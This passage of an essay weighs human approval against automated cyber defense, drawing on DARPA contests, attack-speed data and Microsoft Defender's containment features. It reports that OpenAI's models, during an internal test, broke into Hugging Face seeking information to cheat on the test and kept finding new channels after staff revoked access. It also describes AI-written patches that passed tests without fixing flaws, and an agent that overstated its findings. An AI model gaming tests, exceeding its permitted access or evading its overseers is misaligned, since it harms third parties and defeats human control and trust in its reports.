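Price and colleagues report that competitors proved only 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable. That puts q at about 0.24, so waiting was better as long as d was six rounds (half an hour) or fewer. Under these rules, even a person who took Geer's 20 minutes to approve each patch could have done better than software that patched everything immediately.

That result depends on the penalties the organizers chose. A successful attack took away half of a round's points and an outage took away all of them, and the losses from an attack stopped as soon as the patch was in. A real thief who copies a customer database in the first five minutes has already done most of the harm. Still, the organizers had reason to penalize downtime, since companies rarely tolerate it.

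Shellphish patched almost everything at once because it expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs. That would have been the right choice at that rate, but the actual rate was lower, and the team lost about 17,000 points to downtime. When it recalculated its score under other strategies, it found that it would have finished second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched each program only after attacking it, on the assumption that rivals would copy the attack.

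A system that did nothing would have scored 255,678 points by Team Shellphish's estimate and 258,500 according to *The Only Winning Move* (2016), an independent analysis of the round scores. Either score would have earned third place and $750,000. Both estimates assume that rivals would have attacked the same way if one opponent had never patched, which nobody can check. *The Only Winning Move* attributes the result more to the difficulty of the task than to bad rules, since a good enough system would have easily beaten an idle one.

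A team that waits for an attack before patching also has to notice the attack. Team Shellphish thought patching on attack was the best strategy but found attacks very hard to recognize, because a service crash could mean an exploit or only a failed attempt. ForAllSecure took advantage of this by having Mayhem send crashes even when it could not turn them into exploits, hoping that rivals would patch in response and lose a round. Another team planted a fake flaw in its own programs that looked easy to exploit but that no attack could reach, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. So even in the first contest of this kind, teams designed attacks to trigger automatic responses that would set their rivals back.

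The patches also did damage. Shellphish had tested its patching methods on the programs from the qualifying round and found that fewer than 2% of patches broke a program or slowed it badly, so it dropped testing during the final. There, its system, Mechanical Phish, had to withdraw 17 of 78 patches, or 22%. In round 39 the system patched a program, and for the next two rounds the measured performance of all its other patched programs fell sharply, probably because of interference between services on the same machine. Mechanical Phish treated this as a fault in the patches and withdrew all of them. It earned 1,048 points in round 40, when an idle system would have earned 2,900. A person who saw every service slow down at once might have suspected the measurement, but nobody was allowed to intervene.

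### Mayhem's stall and the human tournament

Mayhem also failed partway through the final. It was designed to send some traffic in every round, even if only to confuse its rivals, but its team noticed in the data from DARPA that the traffic had stopped. The engineers could see from the machine's power use and temperature that it was still working on something, but they had no way to reach it. *The Only Winning Move* attributes the stall to Mayhem taking too long to receive data. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported the crash the next day. Mayhem's last successful attack came in round 49.

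Mayhem still won by 8,006 points, partly because it had built a lead and partly because a system could score well by doing nothing. Its scores from round 50 to the end, as published in *The Only Winning Move*, add up to 125,028 points, within 300 of what an idle system would have scored. Five of its six rivals scored less over the same rounds with their systems running, and only Xandra scored more, by about 1,500 points. Although the victory is good evidence that Mayhem performed well in its first 50 rounds, it does little to show that software could be left alone for a working day.

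The organizers of DEF CON, a hacking conference that opened the next day, invited Mayhem to play against human teams in the conference's tournament. According to DARPA (2016), Walker expected it to come last, and it did, 15th of 15. It scored 72,047 points, about 1,300 fewer than the team just above it, while the winner scored 113,555. Brumley writes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. He also recalls a human team that suspected a line of code could be exploited but could not work out how, while Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. *Mechanical Phish* (2018) describes how Shellphish entered a human team that used Shellphish's system for help. The team came tenth, but without a score for the same people working alone, it is hard to measure how much the system helped. The ranking is also ten years old, so it does not show what current AI can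 do.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest moved from custom-made programs to real open-source software, which anyone can read and companies build into their products. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's description of its system, calls the earlier contest a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture. The new contest also tested large language models, which did not exist in 2016. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, confirms that the rules still strictly prohibited human interaction.

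Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. Several of them belonged to finalist teams, including the winning one, and others worked for the organizers. Seven of 42 entrants reached the final, which ran for about 143 hours. Each finalist had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organizers took 24 projects, including the web tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, and planted 63 flaws in them, most modeled on old ones. Some tasks covered a whole project and others only a recent change to it. Systems submitted patches, inputs that triggered flaws, and judgments on whether warnings from other tools were correct. They could also link related findings into one report.

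Unlike in 2016, the systems did not attack each other, and nobody ran the patched software as a service. Speed mattered because a submission at the last minute earned half the points of an immediate one. The penalties for errors were small. A system lost about 6% of its points on a task if half of its submissions were wrong and about 13% if 60% were. The penalties still moved Trail of Bits ahead of Theori into second place.

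The organizers also assumed in their scoring that a person would read the results, even though the contest banned people from the work itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers weighted each submission by how much developer time it would save, or waste if it was wrong.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%. An editor's note on the same page confirms that the 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although the article describes it as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified" and Ghanem repeats that. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a patch rate of 61% because, the note explains, the agency originally counted 70 planted flaws.

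The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, including six in C programs. They patched 11 of the 18, all in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues, who later reviewed the contest's records, count 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

A patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per task, but a task is one successful submission of any kind, so this isn't the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws, though several teams often paid to find the same one. This is still cheap compared with the rewards for reporting a single serious flaw, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

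Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori performed worse after their systems were given Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory on the machine that assigned its tasks and never recovered. As with Mayhem in 2016, an engineer with access might have fixed some of these failures in minutes. Scores earned under the ban on human help therefore understate what the same software could do with an operator on call.

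### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears directly on human approval. They had two AI agents, using a language model from February 2025, write patches for the planted flaws, and gave them an input that triggered each flaw. Software then checked that the patched program compiled, that the input no longer caused a crash, and that the project's own tests still passed. Two experts read the patches that passed these checks.

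Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws. The experts judged 20 of those patches (38%) wrong. The other agent, a minimal patch-writing program taken from Team Atlanta's system, produced passing patches for 57 flaws, and the experts judged 26 of them (46%) wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by capping an endless loop at an arbitrary number of steps. Others closed one path to a flaw but left another open. One patch made an image library compute the wrong colors along edges, and another introduced a memory leak.

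Most of the finalists' complete systems did better. The exceptions were Theori and Fuzzing Brain, with only 32% and 23% of their patches correct, respectively, because their systems sent bursts of invalid patches on one or two tasks. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish had no wrong patches, and Zhang and colleagues think strict filtering was probably part of the reason. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. But Shellphish earned less than a third of Team Atlanta's points for patching, so some of its accuracy may have come from attempting less. Newer models surely make fewer of these mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues call the results of early 2026 striking.

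The experiment weakens Ghanem's case for letting software install its own patches when there are automated tests and an automatic undo. The wrong patches had passed automated tests. An automatic undo helps only after somebody notices the problem, and a slow memory leak or slightly wrong colors could go unnoticed for weeks. Having a competent person read a patch therefore adds a check that the usual tests don't provide.

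The experts' work took about one person-week per agent, or roughly 45 minutes per flaw at 40 hours a week. The finalists' systems needed about as long to produce a patch, so review of this quality would double the time to fix a single urgent flaw, to an hour and a half. That delay is small compared with the ten months that DARPA complained of in 2016. Review is harder to scale, because a company can run a hundred copies of the software but can't easily find a hundred reviewers.

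### What became of the systems

After 2016, ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a commercial product. According to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*, Brumley set aside its offensive abilities because he thought defense mattered more. The original machine went to the Smithsonian. Shellphish published the code of Mechanical Phish but called it "a glorified research prototype" that could handle ordinary Linux programs only if they used nothing beyond a few basic functions.

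The AI Cyber Challenge required all seven finalists to publish their systems, and DARPA and its partner agency added $1.4 million in prizes for applying the technology to software that critical infrastructure relies on. Zhang and colleagues see several obstacles to wider use. The systems ran on rented clusters at hundreds of dollars per task, whereas many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers with ordinary computers. Those projects also need a procedure for handling machine-written patches.

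People still decide whether to use the patches, and the systems cannot put anything into a project by themselves. A contractor and two security organizations privately report the real flaws that the finalists found to each project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. They send the input that triggers each flaw and advice on fixing it, and keep the details secret until the maintainers release a fix or 90 days have passed.

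That review is now under pressure from the number of reports. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes what happened in 2026 after Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Those organizations checked their findings before sending them on, but many other people sent maintainers unchecked reports written by AI. The time needed to sort through them will probably delay patches, according to the newsletter. Some programs that pay for reports have closed, and others have banned AI-written ones, but the article does not describe any that began installing patches unread. Maintainers can limit reports in this way partly because they don't have to respond within minutes, as they might during an intrusion.

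### Defenders in simulated networks

Both DARPA contests were about flaws in programs. A defense research partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand began the CAGE challenges in 2021, and these are closer to containment. A program defends a simulated network against a simulated intruder, and at each step it can inspect a machine, remove malware, set up a decoy or restore the machine to a clean state. Programs trained with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error over many simulated attacks, won the first two challenges.

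In the second challenge, which had 13 machines, the defender lost one point for restoring a machine, because its users temporarily lost service, and ten points for each step in which the intruder disrupted the main server. Under this scoring, a restoration is worthwhile if it has a better than one in ten chance of preventing a single step of disruption. The fourth challenge, in 2024, used a larger network with simulated staff, and the defenders lost points when the staff could not work. Researchers have since tried language models as defenders in the same simulator.

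The winning programs learned to weigh disruption against damage, the same tradeoff an analyst faces before isolating a server. But they learned it from penalties the organizers had set, on small networks with intruders who followed a limited set of strategies. A company rarely knows what an hour without a given server costs, and its intruders can try new strategies.

### What the rules leave out

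A wrong action in these contests lost a team points but didn't interrupt anyone's business. In 2016, a team lost the same proportion of points whichever program was offline for a round. A hospital, by contrast, can manage without its booking website for five minutes but probably not without the system that shows drug doses. Shellphish fell behind in a game when Mechanical Phish withdrew all its patches at once, but the same mistake in a company could have disrupted every service the company ran.

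The two DARPA contests also had no comparison group in which a person approved the patches. They show that software can find and patch many flaws by itself, quickly and cheaply, and that some of its patches are wrong. They can't show whether a reviewer would have prevented more harm than the delay caused, because the rules excluded reviewers. To find out, an organizer could run the same system twice on the same programs under live attack, once with a person who can reject each patch and once without, and score each run on both outages and break-ins.

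## Measurements of how fast attacks move

Real attackers set their own pace, unlike competitors in DARPA's contests, where the organizers set it. Security companies' published figures for attack speed range from seconds to months, mainly because they measure different things. Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against fast attacks, and each company counts only the intrusions it sees.

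In the earlier example, human approval changed the outcome only for attacks that take about seven to 25 minutes to do harm. How often approval would change the outcome in practice depends on how many real attacks fall in that range.

### Worms

Worms are the oldest machine-speed attacks. In 1988, a Cornell student released the Morris worm, which reached a tenth of the internet within a day, though that figure is an estimate because nobody had an exact count of the machines online.

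SQL Slammer, in 2003, was far faster. Its infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and at that rate one infected machine becomes about a thousand in 85 seconds. Researchers can time such a worm because it probes internet addresses at random, including blocks of unused addresses. Probes to those blocks almost certainly come from infected machines, so researchers can count them over time to estimate how fast the worm is growing. This method measures the early spread across the whole internet, before Slammer's own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it down.

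WannaCry infected millions of systems in 2017, by Hutchins's count. It also encrypted the files on each machine, which neither of the other two worms did. Hutchins stopped it on the day it broke out by registering a web address that the worm looked up before it ran. That protected machines the worm had not yet reached but was too late for those it had already encrypted.

Most intrusions are slower than worms, because people look around the network and pick targets. Four measures describe the pace of these intrusions.

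| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | The intruder gets into a first machine | The intruder moves to a second |
| Hand-off time | One criminal group gets in | A second group has access |
| Dwell time | The intruder gets in | Someone detects the intrusion |
| Time to exploit | The software's maker releases a patch | An attacker first exploits the flaw |

Time to exploit can be negative, because attackers sometimes find a flaw before its maker does.

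### Breakout time

The best-known figures for breakout time come from CrowdStrike (2026), which sells a cyber defense platform. Criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025. CrowdStrike calls this 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike bases these figures on the work of its own analysts and threat hunters, and its announcement doesn't state how many intrusions they cover or how widely the times varied.

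The average breakout time isn't enough to show whether approval is too slow. Ten intrusions that each reach breakout in 29 minutes have the same average as five that take ten minutes and five that take 48. A defense that needs 25 minutes with approval would act before breakout in every case in the first group but only half the cases in the second. Software that needs seven minutes without approval would act in time in all ten cases in either group.

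The average also leaves out every intrusion that defenders stopped on the first machine, because those have no breakout time to measure. Slow intruders are easier to stop there, so the intruders in the data are probably faster than intruders in general.

A breakout usually comes before any serious harm. When the intruder reaches a second machine, the defender has two to isolate instead of one, which is worse but still manageable if the attacker needs several more hours to find anything valuable. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, says security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win". To do that, they need to finish before the adversary does serious harm, which is easier than being faster at every step.

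The 27-second record is a poor argument for removing approval. The software in the example would have been more than six minutes late, and even the isolation at QNET took over two minutes from the first alert. Only protections already in place, such as a rule that blocks connections between workstations, help against an intruder that fast.

### Hand-off time and dwell time

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) bases its annual figures on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a Google company that investigates breaches for paying clients. In some intrusions, one criminal group breaks in and then passes the access to another group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

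The 22-second figure measures how long an installation takes, after the two criminal groups have already agreed on the arrangement. The first group now often installs the second group's malware or hidden connections during the initial infection, so the second group has everything it needs from the start. The criminals make their decision before the attack, as Ghanem wants defenders to do.

Hand-offs are also uncommon. They occurred in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A group that receives access also may not use it immediately. In one case, the second group's earliest hands-on activity came about 70 minutes after the first infection. That group eventually destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware. A person with 20 minutes to decide could have isolated the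 infected machine well before the second group started work, if somebody had noticed the infection and taken it seriously.

The first infection is hard to take seriously because it often looks like routine malware. Kutscher advises security teams to treat such alerts as high priority and clean up before the second group begins. When the hand-off took eight hours, a team could often leave a minor overnight alert for the morning shift, but now it can't safely do that. This speed pressure is real, but it falls mostly on the decision to isolate one workstation, which does little harm if it's a mistake. A company can pre-authorize that step or pay someone to work nights.

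Mandiant's median dwell time, by contrast, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and also 122 days for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Some intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so they can no longer find out how such an intruder got in.

Both trends can hold because they describe different intruders. Kutscher writes that in 2025 criminal groups optimized for immediate impact while espionage groups optimized for staying hidden. A ransomware group has to announce itself to get paid, and its ransom note ends the dwell time even if the victim's security team never noticed anything. If investigators see more espionage in a given year, the median dwell time rises even if every criminal is faster than before. According to Help Net Security, long espionage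 cases and the North Korean workers account for much of the 2025 increase.

A single intrusion can also be fast by one measure and slow by another. A criminal group may hand over access to a second group in 22 seconds, after which the second group explores the network for two weeks. *BusinessWorld's AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* covers an incident report by Unit 42, the response team of Palo Alto Networks, that describes both fast breaches and intruders who remain hidden for extended periods.

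For the long cases, the time spent on approval hardly matters, since twenty minutes is about 0.1% of 14 days. Detecting intruders one day sooner saves as much time as removing 72 such approvals. Organizations that discovered the intrusion themselves took a median of about nine days, against 25 days for those that learned of it from someone outside, so better detection could help a lot. A careful person is also particularly useful in these cases, because a spy who has been inside for four months may have several ways back in, and closing only the first one found would warn the spy and leave the others open.

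### From a published flaw to an attack

Slammer appeared about six months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and WannaCry about two months after. Defenders now often get much less time. Google's threat intelligence group measured an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. It estimates −7 days for 2025, which means that attackers exploited flaws an average of a week before a patch existed.

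That average can be negative even when defenders have time to patch most of the flaws. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and two others 10 and 29 days after theirs. The mean is −7 days, yet defenders had at least ten days to install the patch for two of the three flaws. The mix may be similar in CrowdStrike's figures, in which attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. The mean also leaves out flaws that attackers never exploit, which are most of the flaws that researchers publish.

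The tracker behind the Cipher Brief essay measures from public disclosure instead, and its figure for 2026 is under a day. Such a measurement depends on what counts as an exploit. After the maintainers of the PHP programming language patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably written by AI, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

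*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes attacks on two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws in late August 2026, before anyone had disclosed them. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used large language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organizations. In one of them, the intruder went from a first foothold to domain administrator within minutes, which gave them control of the accounts on the whole network.

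The PaperCut victims had four days to patch before the mass campaign, which was ample time for the 45 minutes that experts spent on each patch after the AI Cyber Challenge. Once the intruder was inside, they had minutes to contain it, and at least one of them probably had no time for a 20-minute approval. People often cite the evidence on exploitation as a reason to automate everything, but it suggests that humans have more time to review a patch than to review a decision to isolate a system.

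The number of patches may be a bigger problem than the time for each one. Google found that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). If a company has one qualified reviewer and twice as many urgent patches, some patches will have to wait for review. In August, attackers also exploited 22 zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. These flaws have no patch to approve at the time of the attack, so defenders have to rely on detection and containment.

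### Attacks run by AI agents

A person running an intrusion spends much of the time reading results and deciding what to try next. An AI agent, a language model that can operate other software and act on the results, can do this itself and doesn't stop at night. Mandiant did not consider the breaches of 2025 to be the direct result of AI. Cases since then have been more serious, but few have complete timings.

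Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI, Claude, against about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, and Claude needed their approval before exploiting a flaw, using stolen passwords to go further, or removing data.

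These attackers kept a human in the loop, and it took them little time. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. When Claude extracted a database, it worked for two to six hours and the review took five to 20 minutes. The reviews took roughly 3–6% as long as the work they covered. They were also useful, because Claude overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Since these attackers could take ten minutes to approve an action, it is hard to argue that any defender who does the same must lose.

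Claude sent several requests per second at its peak, a rate Anthropic calls "physically impossible" for people. The stages of the attack still took hours. An AI agent can do each step at machine speed but may need many steps, so its request rate is a poor guide to how much time a defender has.

A later case took less time. In the second quarter of 2026, attackers who had already broken into an organization's cloud systems set up a group of AI agents that compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, not counting the original break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that parts of the operation, such as fixing errors, ran without an operator.

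Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which an attacker used AI agents to do in under ten hours what would normally take people around two weeks. A person set the goals and made the consequential decisions. The attacker told Unit 42 about the AI during the ransom negotiations and also had an agent write an 80-page report on the victim's security weaknesses. The two-week figure is an estimate by Unit 42, which sells defenses against such attacks. If two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, the agents worked about eight times as fast as people would, and the rest of the difference in calendar time comes from the agents not stopping for nights and weekends.

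The attacker also tried to plant hidden access in the code that sets up the company's cloud systems, but rules against unapproved changes to that code blocked this part of the attack. Unit 42 recommends requiring several people to review every such change, and automating containment so that it revokes passwords and isolates accounts at the same time. Slow approval of routine code changes is useful because it delays an intruder, but waiting for approval during containment would delay the defender.

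#### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the best-documented case, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system that ran the entire intrusion over a weekend. OpenAI then found that its own models were responsible and had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability. In a statement quoted in Moyo's *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (2026), OpenAI said the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test.

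*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents went from a first foothold to control of several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed. Thirteen hours is ample time for a 20-minute approval, and thousands of failed actions give a detector many chances to flag an attack.

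Hugging Face's detection software, which uses language models to sort signals, flagged the intrusion, but the company took two days after that to end the attack, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal. An automatic response might have prevented most of that delay, but so might alerting an engineer on Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. It also used AI to analyze the record of the attack in hours, work that it says would usually take days. Both measures shorten the defender's delay and still leave the decision to people.

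OpenAI was slower to understand what its models were doing. It had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. Staff revoked the stolen credentials and fixed the flaw, but the agents found another way to communicate four days later. OpenAI identified the larger attack on its own systems on 19 July. It connected the attack to Hugging Face the next day, when it asked for help revoking some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the breach. Faster approval would not have helped OpenAI during the weeks when it didn't understand what the agents were doing.

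#### Google's fully automated case

In November 2026, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran without a human in the loop at any stage. Two months earlier, Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. The evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed. It held data stolen from victims and a system that turned newly released patches into attacks and launched them by itself. The operators wrote notes in Russian and seem to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

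Whether the attack Google reported was the first autonomous one depends on the definition. Hugging Face had already described its own intrusion as autonomous from end to end, though nobody had ordered that intrusion. Google claims specifically that attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws, but what happened after each break-in is less clear. The system was labeled a pilot in its settings.

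The published accounts are good evidence that attackers can now do this work without people. But they also give no duration for any of these attacks, so they don't show how long a defender would have had. Google adds that such tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects them to become stealthier. On the same day, Google promoted its own AI defense product in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

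Attackers are also running AI agents more often. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using a freely available AI hacking tool since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike tracked 26 attackers of this kind in 30 days and that, according to Meyers, they complete full intrusions in minutes. If that is typical, these attacks are much faster than those that took six to 13 hours, and a 20-minute approval would matter much more often than in 2025.

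### A 14-minute attack that nobody noticed

In November 2026, David Kennedy, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, told CNN about a breach at a customer he was helping. According to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA*, Kennedy said that AI agents got in, stole a substantial amount of data and encrypted the company's entire file system within 14 minutes. International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) notes that the incident remains unverified. Kennedy did not name the company, so he is the only source for the timings.

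The 14 minutes fall inside the range where waiting for a person's approval could decide the outcome. The table compares five of the measured times with the defense from the earlier example, which responds after about seven minutes when software decides and 25 when a person does.

| Time since the attacker got in | What has happened | Software deciding | Person approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds | Fastest breakout in CrowdStrike's data | Too late | Too late |
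| 4 minutes | Data theft begins in one CrowdStrike case | Too late | Too late |
| 14 minutes | Files encrypted in Kennedy's case | In time | Too late |
| 29 minutes | Average criminal breakout in 2025 | In time | Barely in time |
| 70 minutes | Second group starts work in one Mandiant case | In time | In time |

Kennedy's is the only one of the five measurements in which removing approval changes the result, and even there some of the data might have been gone after seven minutes. The five mix averages with single cases, so they can't show what share of all attacks falls into that range. No company has published the distribution needed to work that out.

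The table also assumes that the company detects every attack within five minutes. Kennedy's customer noticed nothing for about four and a half hours, until its systems produced errors and restarted, and staff saw an outage. With detection that slow, the defense would have taken about 290 minutes if a person approved the response and about 272 if software decided, while the attack took 14.

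## What deployed tools do without asking

The comparison between seven minutes and 25 applies only if a company lets its software act alone. Product manuals and published cases show which actions vendors already let their software take and which limits customers keep in place. Most of this evidence comes from the vendors.

### From spam filters to playbooks

Automatic defense began with actions that do little harm when they are wrong. For decades, antivirus programs have quarantined files and spam filters have diverted messages. A filter at a large company may sort a million messages a day, too many for people to approve each decision, and a mistake usually means that someone reads a message late.

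Intrusion prevention systems applied the same idea to network traffic. An intrusion detection system watches traffic and raises alerts. A prevention system also drops traffic that looks like an attack, so a false positive breaks a legitimate connection. In a white paper, the security company Darktrace (2018) called earlier automated tools "insufficient and sometimes counter-productive", partly because of disruptive blocking and false positives. Darktrace was selling a replacement, but its complaint is consistent with a wrong block doing more harm than a wrong alert.

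Playbooks gave customers more choice. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes one that isolates a computer when Defender reports a severe infection on it. The administrator chooses whether the playbook acts at once or waits for approval, and how long the isolation lasts. Anyone can read such a playbook and know what it will do. But it reacts to a single alert, even a misleading one, and someone has to update it as the network changes.

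### Microsoft stops asking about files

Defender originally waited for a person's approval before removing a malicious file. Microsoft made full automation the default for new customers from 16 August 2020. On 16 February 2021 it switched over existing customers who had signed up for preview features, though they could switch back.

israelcohen (2021), a Microsoft employee posting under that username, explained the change in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*. Detection had become more accurate, and Microsoft had added a way to undo removals. In thousands of cases, fully automated organizations had contained threats while others stayed at high risk because actions were waiting for approval. Customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware removed than customers with less.

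The 40% figure is weak evidence that automation protects better. Customers who chose full automation may have differed in other ways, such as having more malware to remove. Part of the gap also arises because proposed actions expire if nobody answers them within seven days. The post reports how much malware was removed but not how many harmless files were removed by mistake. Still, this is a clear documented case of speed pressure removing human approval for a low-regret action.

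Customers who want to keep some control can choose which folders require their approval. At one level, Defender cleans up temporary and download folders automatically and requires approval for everything else. At another, it requires approval only for core system folders, where deleting the wrong file could stop the computer from working.

### How attack disruption decides

Microsoft launched automatic attack disruption in November 2022, according to gHacks' *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Automatic Attack Disruption promises an end of ransomware*. The feature acts on accounts and whole machines, and it is on by default. Microsoft says Defender first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, then works out which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and finally contains them.

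Combining signals can make a verdict much more reliable. Suppose healthy accounts outnumber hijacked ones by a thousand to one, and each of several warning signs is 30 times as common on hijacked accounts. An account with one sign has only about a 3% chance of being hijacked. With three signs the chance is about 96%, and with four it is over 99%. These figures assume the signs are independent, and often they aren't. For example, an approved migration could easily produce an unusual login, a burst of file changes and connections to unfamiliar servers together.

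Microsoft uses several kinds of machine learning for this, including models of how accounts and machines are connected, and small language models. It trains them on past incidents and data from its products. It first runs each new detector in audit mode, so staff can check its verdicts before it can trigger any action. Microsoft gradually releases the detectors that pass to customers, and its experts continue to review what the detectors do.

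The 99% precision figure covers all of Defender's automatic containment, not only isolation. Microsoft bases it on real use and decides which detections were correct by combining machine learning outputs, signals from its other products and the judgment of its experts. Some of the evidence used to check a detection is therefore the same kind used to make it, so the check might repeat the detector's mistakes.

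Precision can also average 99% overall but be much lower for some customers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 containments are at ordinary offices, and one of those is a mistake. The other 100 are at a software company whose engineers' work looks a lot like hacking, and nine of those are mistakes. Overall precision is 99%, but at the software company it is 91%. By the earlier cost condition, acting at once on a $200 laptop there is still worthwhile if waiting would cost more than about $20. For the $1 million production line, the drop in precision from 99% to 91% raises the threshold from about $10,100 to about $99,000. Restricting the software to laptops therefore protects a customer more than raising precision from 91% to 99% does.

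trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an independent guide for security staff, makes a similar point: the 99% describes the detectors and can't tell a particular company how many false positives to expect.

### What Defender does to accounts and machines

These are the main actions that attack disruption can take without approval.

| Action | What happens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
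| Contain a device | Other computers running Defender refuse traffic to and from it | Protects only computers running Defender |
| Contain an internet address | The same, for a machine that doesn't run Defender | The customer can exempt addresses |
| Contain a user | Computers running Defender refuse the account's logins, file access or other requests | Temporary |
| Disable a user | The organization's account system suspends the account | Needs permission to change accounts |
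| Isolate a device | The device cuts itself off from almost everything except Defender | Workstations only, for a set time |

Microsoft added user containment in 2023 because an attacker who controls a domain controller can re-enable an account that was disabled centrally. With containment, every protected computer blocks the account itself, even if it belongs to an administrator.

In a case Microsoft reported from June of that year, attackers broke into an industrial engineering firm on a Sunday evening. About half an hour after they became active, they used a hijacked account on a machine without Defender to try to encrypt the firm's computers. Defender had already flagged the account as malicious, so the computers it protected blocked the attempt. The attackers tried again later that day with other accounts, and Defender contained those too. Microsoft reports that no computer running Defender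 was encrypted, but does not say what happened to the others.

The second attack began at about four in the morning at a medical research lab. Attackers reset an administrator's password and started searching the network within minutes. Defender contained the account, but the attackers still had open sessions on two servers. The lab's security team ended those sessions and disabled the account. From September 2023, Defender could end such sessions itself.

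Software took over that step from people within about a month, but isolation took much longer. People had been able to isolate a machine by hand in Defender since 2017, but Microsoft didn't preview automatic isolation until May 2026. The preview left out servers, although Defender can still contain them in narrower ways. So Microsoft has repeatedly widened the set of pre-authorized responses, as critics of advance approval would expect, but more slowly where a mistake would do more harm.

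Microsoft argues that automatic action can be especially reliable on critical servers because they have fewer harmless events, so a detection there is more likely to be real. The base-rate calculation in the earlier example supports this. If the detector watched 100,000 harmless events instead of a million, with the same ten attacks, false alarms would fall from 1,000 to 100 and precision would rise from 1% to 9%. But a wrong action on a critical server also does far more harm, which is presumably why Defender blocks only some of the server's traffic.

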